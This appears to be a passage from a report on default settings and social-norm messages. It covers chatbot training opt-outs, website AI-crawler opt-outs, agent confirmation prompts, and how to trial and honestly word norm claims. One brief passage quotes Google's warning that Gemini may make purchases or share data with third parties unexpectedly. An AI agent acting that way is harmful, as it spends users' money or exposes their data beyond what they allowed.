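When people are evenly split on a yes-or-no choice, 0.12 and 0.23 standard deviations are about 6 and 12 percentage points. Both are well below 27 but many times the roughly half a point that an average norm message might achieve. The group also includes other ways of arranging options, so the estimate for defaults alone could be higher or lower.

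Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these averages hide wide variation. Under the same models, the nudges with positive effects have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But an average of only the positive effects is always positive, and a bell curve centered on 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3 is enough to produce the 0.26. A company choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

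The article's other objection is stronger. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, a shortage of negative results implies that researchers left many unpublished. But if most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, the published results would look the same and the corrected average would be too low. The objection applies equally to the corrected averages for norm messages, which come from the same method.

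Defaults have also held up in research on sustainable food, where norm messages have done badly. *A Meta-Analysis Assessing the Effectiveness of Demand-Side Interventions for Sustainable Food Consumption* (2026) combined 306 estimates from 110 articles, including only actual behaviour and choices with real stakes. After correction for severe publication bias, the effects of defaults and of making an option more available persisted, while the estimates for other types of intervention shrank notably. Paul Lohmann, one of the researchers, told Busch (2026), in *Small on average*, that information alone "does not do much to change behaviour." It seems reasonable to expect a default to outperform a message by a wide margin, but not necessarily by 27 points.

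### How training opt-outs work at the chatbot companies

In 2025, Anthropic changed its default toward sharing chats for training. Previously, it trained on people's conversations with Claude only if they had switched the setting on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). On August 28, it announced that it was "giving users the choice" to let their chats improve its models (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*). Existing users had until October 8 to accept the new terms and choose, and had to choose to keep using Claude after that. If they shared their chats, Anthropic would keep them for up to five years instead of 30 days.

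The pop-up worked more like a default than a forced choice, in which everybody has to answer. It had a prominent black "Accept" button and, below it, a much smaller switch already set to "On," according to *Anthropic users face a new choice*, a news report from that month. Anyone who pressed the button without changing the switch agreed to share. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* noted that the option was also switched on for new users when they signed up.

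Anthropic had been the last of six leading developers still asking consumers for permission before training on their chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the six developers' privacy policies, found that all of them now trained on consumers' chats by default, but on business customers' data only if those customers opted in. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) confirms both defaults for ChatGPT.

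Turning a setting off doesn't stop every use of a conversation, and the exceptions differ.

| Company | Setting | What can still happen when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Improve the model for everyone | If the user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Voice chats and Codex, its coding agent, have separate settings. |
| Google | Keep Activity | If the user sends feedback, Google may use it with the last 24 hours of chats. People may review chats to protect Google, its users and the public. |
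| Anthropic | Help improve Claude | Anthropic may use conversations that its safety classifiers flag. Older chats stay in models it has already trained. |

Opting out of training also affects chat history differently on each service. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says users can stop training and keep their chat history. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a single setting, Keep Activity, that controls both, and Google keeps chats for only 72 hours once it is off. Keep Activity is on by default, according to Martisiute's *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026). Some people who leave it on may dislike the training but want to keep their past conversations.

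None of the three companies seems to publish how many users opt out, and the available research doesn't show it either. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit and found 30,240 about security or privacy. Some people described changing their settings, some said the convenience was worth it, and others thought companies would get their data anyway. These people chose to post on the subject, so their views show that users differ but not how many have opted out.

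### What happened on websites

Website owners face a similar choice about AI training, and their settings are public. Most sites have a file called robots.txt that lists what crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may take. In the European Union, companies may generally mine web pages they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form such as robots.txt. Many owners never write the file themselves because the platform that runs their site does it for them.

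In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The rates on particular platforms were very different.

| Platform | How the opt-out works | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, online shops | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
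| Shoptet, online shops | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% in its three main countries |
| Cloudflare, web security and delivery | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, website builder | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

Site owners weren't randomly assigned to platforms, and shop owners may care more about their content than other site owners do. Cloudflare's customers can also block AI crawlers within its network without changing the file, so Cloudflare's figure is probably too low. Still, these differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 2% and 60%.

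The timing also suggests that the default was responsible. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that the opt-out line appeared on 23 of them between August and mid-September 2026, which fits a single software update much better than 23 separate decisions. That template accounts for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic. Without it, the national rate would be 0.84%, assuming those shops would not otherwise have opted out.

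Someone who measured Czech websites in July and again in October could therefore have announced that opt-outs had risen more than fourfold and that site owners were turning against AI. This would have been false as a dynamic norm message, which describes a change in people's behavior, because one company made the change. Lawenda calls an opt-out signal that a platform sends on the owner's behalf "delegated consent".

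### Why a low opt-out rate isn't a norm of consent

It would be true to tell IdoSell's customers that 95% of shops like theirs refuse AI training, and to tell Squarespace's customers that 99.8% of sites leave the refusal off. But most owners in both groups probably just kept the default setting. A chatbot company with training on by default is in the same position as Squarespace.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users would rather not share their conversations for training, and 90% of users never touch the setting, regardless of preference. If sharing is on by default, 60% of the other 10% opt out, which is 6% of all users. If it is off by default, 40% of that 10% opt in, which is 4% of all users. The company could truthfully report that 94% of users share their chats if the default is on, or that 96% don't if it is off, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

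A message such as "94% of our users help improve the model" uses a descriptive norm to encourage data sharing. A user about to opt out learns that few others do, and may assume that the others looked into it and saw no problem. The default already looks like the company's recommendation, and the figure makes it look as if millions of people agree. No experiment seems to have tested such a message on training settings, and norm messages usually have small effects, so it might reduce opt-outs only slightly. The figure could do more damage in a policy debate if it were presented as proof that users are content.

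A privacy campaign's headline such as "Only 6% of users protect their chats" could discourage opting out in the same way.

A company could find out what people want by giving new users one of the two defaults at random. In the example, 6% of one group would opt out and 4% of the other would opt in. So 6 out of every 10 people who change the setting choose not to share, which matches the 60%. The method overstates how many would refuse if people who dislike sharing are more likely to look for the setting than people who like it, which seems plausible.

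### What can be said honestly instead

The most useful figure would be the share of people who decline when a company asks them directly, with neither answer preselected and both buttons the same size. "When we asked, 6 in 10 people chose not to share" would be a fair norm message if the figure were real, because it describes people's decisions. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up could not have produced such a figure because its switch was set to "On" by default.

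If nobody has asked users directly, a campaign can survey them on whether companies should get permission before training on private chats. The survey measures approval, an injunctive norm, and people can hold this view without ever opening the settings page. Many people who want a choice will not use it, so the campaign should report only the view, such as "most people want to be asked," and not claim that "most people opt out."

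A message can draw on the companies' business terms without needing a survey. For example, it could say, "OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' chats by default. You can choose the same for yours under Settings, Data controls, and you'll keep your chat history." This wording shows that a more private arrangement is ordinary, explains how to get it, and removes a likely worry about losing past chats. Claiming that most businesses refuse to share would be misleading, because most of them have probably kept a default too. A version for Gemini users would have to say that they lose their saved chats.

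### Purchases and teenagers

Defaults can also govern what an AI system does. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "making purchases or sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly," and tells people to supervise it closely and interrupt if necessary. An agent that stops before every payment, unless its user has told it not to, protects people even when they aren't watching.

People switch off safeguards that annoy them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a week, two of which are purchases. If it asks for approval of all 200 and 60% of users turn the requests off, only 40% are still asked before a purchase. If it asks only about purchases and 5% turn the requests off, 95% are still asked. The narrower default protects more people from unwanted purchases, and those who keep it are more likely to read two requests a week than 200, given that users of coding agents approve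 more than nine in ten requests. It doesn't protect against other mistakes, such as deleting a file, so a maker would want the agent to also ask before the few actions that nobody can undo.

A maker can count how many people disable each safeguard and how soon. A high rate is a sign that the safeguard interrupts too often or in the wrong places. Telling people that most users keep it on would then be untrue, and it would not fix the safeguard.

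Companies have sometimes set more protective defaults for teenagers. In November 2024, the setting that let Google use Gemini chats to improve its AI was on by default for adults and off by default for users under 18, who could turn it on (Google, 2024). OpenAI lets a parent's or guardian's settings limit whether a young person can change the training option. This restriction is stronger than a default and easier to justify for children than for adults. Both protections depend on the company knowing the user's age, so a 15-year-old who has entered a false birth date gets the adult settings.

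Figures from a protective default need the same care as figures from a permissive one. If most teenagers' chats stay out of training because Google left the setting off, that doesn't show that teenagers are careful about privacy.

### Who should choose the default

Whoever sets a default usually has a stake in it. Chatbot companies want conversations to train on, and they have designed their settings to get them. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) gathered 90 examples of recent AI-related changes in 53 apps and websites. New AI features tended to get the most prominent space on the screen, while the option to keep one's data out of training was often buried among other settings. On X, it took five steps to reach. The researchers collected examples that they and their contacts came across, so the collection doesn't measure how common these designs are.

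People treat a default as advice. A user who trusts the company may leave training on, believing that somebody has weighed the user's interests. But Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect when people doubted the motives behind them. People might therefore be less likely to keep a safety default set by a company known for self-serving settings than the same default set by a hospital or a school.

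Anthropic told users that shared chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. If that is right, some sharing makes AI safer for everyone, and people who opt out benefit without contributing. That doesn't mean the company should decide for users, but a campaign that treats every opt-out as a gain for safety would ignore this possible benefit of sharing. Opting out protects the user's privacy, which is a good enough reason to do it.

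*User Privacy and Large Language Models* recommends that policymakers require companies to ask before training on chats. A general rule has an advantage over appeals to individual companies because a developer that asks first while its rivals don't will collect less data. Anthropic's policy change is consistent with this competitive pressure, although the company did not mention competitors in its announcement.

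A well-meant default can override what people want. Lawenda points out that a platform's opt-out protects shop owners who would never have acted but also makes the decision for them, and that one change could make thousands of small shops visible or invisible to AI assistants. A shopkeeper who wants chatbots to recommend the shop may not know that the platform blocks their crawlers. Shoptet's default reduces this risk by allowing search engines while refusing AI training.

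Lawenda describes three ways platforms can handle the problem. They can set a default and tell owners about it, ask every owner during sign-up, or set no default and leave owners to act. A disclosed default reaches the most people, and asking gives the clearest evidence of what each person wants. Leaving it to owners respects their freedom, but the figures of 2% and below show that hardly any of them act.

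People whom a default wrongly excludes from AI training can turn sharing on at any time and lose nothing by the delay, but people whom it wrongly includes can't fully undo it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning the setting off does not remove earlier chats from models the company has already trained. This favors either leaving training off until the user agrees or asking everyone to choose, with no answer preselected. Companies would lose the conversations of people who are happy to share but never get around to saying so, and if training is off by default, that could be nearly everyone who is happy to share.

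Asking first is also the better default for purchases, because confirming a payment takes a few seconds, while reversing a wrong one can take weeks. But for harmless and frequent actions, such as opening a file the user has just mentioned, the interruption may be worse than the mistake, and letting the agent go ahead is the better default.

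## Testing a message and stating the norm truthfully

Some safe settings don't suit everyone, so a company can't make them the default, and a message may be the best option left. Nobody can reliably predict which norm messages will work, so the sender should test one before relying on it. Suppose an AI agent has a delete confirmation setting, which makes the agent ask before it deletes a file. One user in five has turned it on, up from one in ten in January. The agent's maker wants to know whether telling users about this rise would persuade more of them to use the setting.

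### Running the trial

The maker should first choose an outcome that its logs record, such as whether a user has delete confirmation turned on 30 days after the notice. Stated intentions are a poor substitute. *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which people who read a message about their peers rated their intention to use a health chatbot at 2.92 on average, compared with 2.61 for people who read one about experts. That result doesn't show whether anyone used the chatbot. Clicks on a notice are little better. The Facebook announcements that drew more people to look at security features did not make those who looked more likely to adopt them.

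The maker then assigns users at random to three groups over the same weeks. One group gets no notice. Another gets a plain reminder, such as "You can make the agent ask before it deletes files." The norm group gets the same reminder plus "The share of users who do this has doubled since January, from 10% to 20%." Suppose that a month later the setting is on for 20% of the group with no notice, 22% of the reminder group and 22.3% of the norm group. The norm has added 0.3 percentage points to the effect of the reminder. Without the reminder group, the maker would have attributed the whole 2.3-point increase to the norm.

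Harries, Rettie and colleagues (2013), in *Is social norms marketing effective?*, suggest that earlier research on electricity use may have confused the effect of a norm with the effect of personal feedback. They metered the electricity use of 316 UK residents for 16 weeks. Some residents got no feedback, some saw their own use, and some saw their own use and the local average. Both kinds of feedback cut use by about 3%. People who saw the local average engaged more with the information but saved no more electricity. With about a hundred people per group, though, the trial could easily have missed an extra saving of a percent or two.

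A trial also needs to check whether people noticed the message, believed it and changed their estimate of what others do. Without these checks, a null result is hard to interpret, yet only 17 of the 89 health trials pooled by Papakonstantinou and colleagues checked whether participants were aware of the norm and understood it. In *Normative messages and students' intentions to engage in collaborative learning* (Afsharimehr, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026), 183 students in Tehran read messages about group reading. Some messages described how common it was, and others described a rise. The wording made no difference to students' intentions, but those who read about a rise were no more likely to perceive one, so the experiment could not show whether perceiving a rise matters.

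*Eating for Two?*, the protocol for a study of messages about diet in pregnancy, includes checks that a sender could use. The researchers planned to ask participants what the message was, whether its percentage seemed low or high, and how credible it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Software would record how long they looked at it. The agent's maker could ask a few hundred users in the norm group similar questions, and ask users in all three groups to guess how many others have the setting on. It should ask after recording the outcome, because the questions draw attention to the setting.

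| What users in the norm group report | Likely reason the message failed | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| They don't remember the notice | They saw it at the wrong moment | Show it when the agent is about to delete something |
| They remember it but doubt it | The figure clashes with their experience | Give the source, or drop the figure |
| They believe it, but their guesses match the other groups' | They already knew | Send a different message |
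| Their guesses changed, but not their settings | Their choice doesn't depend on other users, or something else stops them | Fix the obstacle |

The maker should compare the results for everyone in each group, including people who ignored the notice. People who read notices are probably more careful to begin with, so counting only readers would make the message look more effective than it is.

The maker should also compare people who got the message with people who didn't, separately for those above and below the norm, because a message that moves the two groups in opposite directions can have no average effect. Verkooijen and colleagues (2015), in *The power of regression to the mean*, divided students by whether they ate more or less fruit than average, then gave a norm message to half of each group a week later. They did the same with unhealthy snacks in another study. The message did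 not change what students ate in either study, compared with similar students who got no message. For a yes-or-no setting, the maker can count how many users who had it off turn it on, and how many who had it on turn it off. The notice could discourage users who already have delete confirmation on, since it tells them that 80% of users have it off.

In 34 of the 89 health trials, researchers measured the outcome immediately after the message. The agent's maker should check the settings again after about three months, because by then some users who turned on delete confirmation may have tired of the prompts and turned it off.

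Finally, the maker should publish the result even if the message had no effect. Registering the trial beforehand is the best way to make that commitment credible. Berger and Epper (2025), in *Ambiguity and valence of descriptive norms*, registered an experiment on climate messages 16 days before it began. Their public entry lists the main outcome, the planned 3,200 participants and the smallest effect they could reliably detect.

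Leaving out unpublished results can make nudges look more effective than they are. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, compared nudge experiments in academic journals with every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test such methods at scale. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the units' trials. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A company can mislead itself in the same way. If it tests 20 wordings that have no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement.

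### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the maker hopes the norm will raise use of delete confirmation from 20% to 21%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance that a useless message will appear to have an effect (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size (the power). The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

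Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 0.20 and 0.21. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures random variation and equals 0.16 + 0.1659, or 0.3259. The bottom of the fraction is 0.01², or 0.0001. So *n* is 7.85 × 0.3259 / 0.0001, which is about 25,600 people per group, or 76,800 for all three groups. Because the formula squares the difference between the shares, halving the expected effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

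| Rise from 20% to | People per group | How plausible the rise is |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5% | 101,400 | About what an average norm message might achieve |
| 21% | 25,600 | A good result for a norm message |
| 21.4% | 13,100 | The average gain in the nudge units' trials |
| 25% | 1,100 | Rare for a norm message |

Hardaker and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect of 0.028 standard deviations, the average in the larger environmental studies, takes at least 40,100 people in two groups combined. Most published trials are far smaller, and even in the larger environmental studies, fewer than half of the estimates came from samples that big.

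Comparing a message's effect on people above the norm with its effect on people below it takes even more people. If half of the sample is on each side, each estimate uses only half the data, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so detecting the difference takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

The agent's maker can run a much smaller test by using what it already knows about its users. Suppose it tests the notice only on people who have delete confirmation off, who make up 80% of all users. Within a month, 2% of the reminder group and 3.25% of the norm group turn the setting on. The norm's gain across all users is still one point (0.8 × 1.25), but the formula now gives only about 2,600 people per group, because the results have much less random variation when nearly everyone leaves the setting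 alone. This design can't detect people turning the setting off, so it suits a notice that the maker will show only to people who have it off.

An employer may have to randomize whole teams instead of individuals, since colleagues talk about the notices they get. That requires a larger sample because people on the same team tend to behave alike. With teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.05 between members, the trial needs 1.45 times as many people (1 + 9 × 0.05).

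### What a small organization can do

A firm that gives 200 employees a reminder and another 200 the same reminder plus a norm could reliably detect the norm's effect only if it raised the share who act from 20% to about 32% or more. Almost no norm message has that large an effect. The trial could also mislead the firm, because with groups this small a difference must reach about 8 points to be statistically significant. If the norm's true effect is one point, a significant gain would exaggerate it about eightfold.

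The firm would do better to send the plain reminder without a norm. If it still wants to use one, it can ask 20 employees to read a draft, explain it in their own words and say whether they believe the figure. These interviews will quickly reveal a confusing sentence or an implausible number, but they can't show whether the message changes behavior.

Small organizations can also run a trial together. Hardaker and colleagues recommend studies at many sites, which show how much the effect varies from place to place. Detecting a one-point difference between a reminder and a norm would take 128 firms of 400 employees each. The agent's maker already has users in all of those firms, so it is much better placed to run the trial and share the result with its customers.

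### Wording a claim that is true

A norm claim should name the group, the date, the unit (people, sessions or requests) and the source. The table shows how easily a short message can misrepresent the figure behind it. The first and last rows are invented.

| Misleading claim | What is wrong | Accurate claim |
|---|---|---|
| "94% of our users choose to share their chats." | It presents the result of a default as a preference | "We turn sharing on for new users, and 94% have left it on." |
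| "Three in four users keep bypass mode off." | It turns sessions into people | "In 2026, Anthropic reported that three in four Claude Code sessions started with bypass mode off." |
| "Nine in ten people check chatbot answers." | It turns a sense of responsibility into an action | "In F-Secure's 2026 survey, nine in ten American and British chatbot users felt at least partly responsible for checking." |
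| "Half our staff review every payment." | It turns an intention into an action | "In May, half of the 60 staff we surveyed said they intend to review every payment." |

Accurate versions of a norm message are longer and less catchy. If there is no room for one, a plain instruction is better than a shortened norm.

Vague words also let people who would rather not change choose the reading that suits them. Bicchieri (2023) points out in *Norm nudging* that "many" might mean a majority or just a large number, and "the majority" might mean 51% or 90%. An exact figure leaves less room for this. Berger and Epper designed their experiment to compare exact figures such as 74% with phrases such as "more than half."

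Someone reporting a survey can make almost any figure true by choosing whom to count. Berger and Epper's participants read that either 74 or 26 out of 100 earlier respondents supported a ban on combustion-engine cars. According to the registration, these figures came from "selected responses" to an earlier study. Selecting responses this way lets researchers compare the effects of high and low figures. A campaign that did the same would be deceiving its readers, so campaigns should report results for everyone who answered.

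Readers also infer things that a message leaves out. Bicchieri describes an experiment on 23 good and bad behaviors. People who learned that others approved of a good behavior did not infer that it was common, although people who learned that it was common did infer that others approved. So reporting that most users approve of checking probably won't mislead readers into thinking that most users check. With bad behaviors, people did infer from others' approval that the behavior was common. So the message "Most users think it's fine to skip the checks" would spread the belief that most users skip them.

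True claims also go out of date, for instance when the maker changes a default, so each message should have a removal date.

### When readers doubt the figure

An accurate message can fail because people don't believe it. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Responsible drinking ‘social norms’ messages not credible, say students* (2017) describes a study at a UK university in which students were told that most of their peers have six drinks or fewer per occasion. They understood the message but did not believe it, trust it or relate to it, and it did not strengthen their intentions to drink responsibly. *Believe it or not* reports on a six-month campaign at a small private university. Students' drinking and their beliefs about it barely changed, although women drank less. Students' doubts about the messages seem to have been an obstacle there too.

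Bicchieri warns that messages that backfire can also reduce trust in whoever sent them, usually a government. That loss of trust may outlast the message, which is a serious risk for an agent's maker because its users also rely on it for security warnings. If most readers in a small test group doubt a true figure even after seeing its source, the maker should drop the figure.

### Whether norm messages inform or manipulate

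Some people object to norm messages even when they are true. Critics of nudging, as Bicchieri describes them, argue that exploiting psychological biases is hidden manipulation, and that people who don't know what influenced them have not chosen freely, even if they choose well. Bicchieri replies that people are often unaware of what influences them. For example, they may pick an object because of its position and then give another reason. On this view, a choice is still free if the alternatives remain open and visible.

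That is a good answer to the complaint that the influence is hidden, but it would also excuse many advertising tricks. Besides, anyone reading a norm message can see that the sender is citing other people, but not which figures the sender left out.

In *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, Brown (2025) distinguishes informing from persuading by how a communicator selects evidence. Someone who informs picks the evidence an audience would find relevant given the audience's own values, while someone who persuades picks the evidence that leads to a particular result. Persuasion is "sneaky" when it looks like neutral information. Brown imagines a health agency that urges people to quit smoking partly by describing how most people have now quit. Smokers may come to see smoking more negatively without understanding its risks any better.

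By this standard, leaving out a discouraging norm is questionable, even though it prevents a boomerang effect. A chatbot company that reports how many users feel responsible for checking, but not how few regularly check, has picked the figure that suits its purpose. It can answer the objection by stating that purpose openly and making the full results easy to find. "We want you to check doses, and nine in ten users accept some responsibility for checking" is plainly an appeal, while the same figure in a panel headed "How people use our chatbot" looks like a neutral summary. Brown accepts that some people expect health campaigns to persuade them, which makes one-sided messages less wrong. But communicators who are unsure what readers expect should assume they expect balance.

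The share of users who have turned on delete confirmation is also weak evidence of how often the agent deletes the wrong file. The maker probably knows this accident rate and should report it, because it gives people a reason to act other than copying others. The maker could also add a fourth group to its trial and send it the reminder with the accident rate. If that message works as well as the one with the norm, there is little reason to use the norm.

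### Who may choose the behavior to promote

Lades and Delaney's *Nudge FORGOOD* presents an ethics framework with seven considerations: fairness, openness, respect, goals, opinions, options and delegation. Delegation concerns whether the people doing the nudging have the right and the ability to do it. That question is especially difficult with AI because people disagree about what counts as safe.

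A company has a strong claim to promote settings that protect people from its own product's mistakes, because it knows what goes wrong and is partly responsible for it. Its claim is much weaker when the behavior also earns it money or data. LSE's *Corporations FORGOOD* (2023), which adapts the framework to private firms, includes tests of whether a company manages conflicts of interest fairly, whether the people it targets can tell what it is doing, and whether it could defend the practice if a newspaper reported it on the front page. A company that turned chat sharing on for its users and then told them that nearly everyone shares their chats would fail all three tests. Outsiders also can't check a company's figures for a norm unless it gives them access to its logs.

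Governments have authority that companies lack, because voters can remove them. A health ministry that encourages nurses to check AI-generated doses is doing its ordinary job. But a government that publicizes a poll to win support for its own AI bill is using public money to influence the voters who are supposed to hold it to account. It can publish the poll, but it should include the exact question and any results that count against the bill. Officials also need to be competent, and Bicchieri argues that good intentions don't justify a norm message if the sender doesn't understand how it works.

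Nobody delegates power to a campaign group, but it can't change anyone's settings or pass laws, and people can ignore it. It may therefore promote contested goals, such as a ban on superintelligence, as long as it is open about what it wants. It should not present poll support for a ban as neutral advice on using AI safely, because many people who want to use AI safely don't want a ban.
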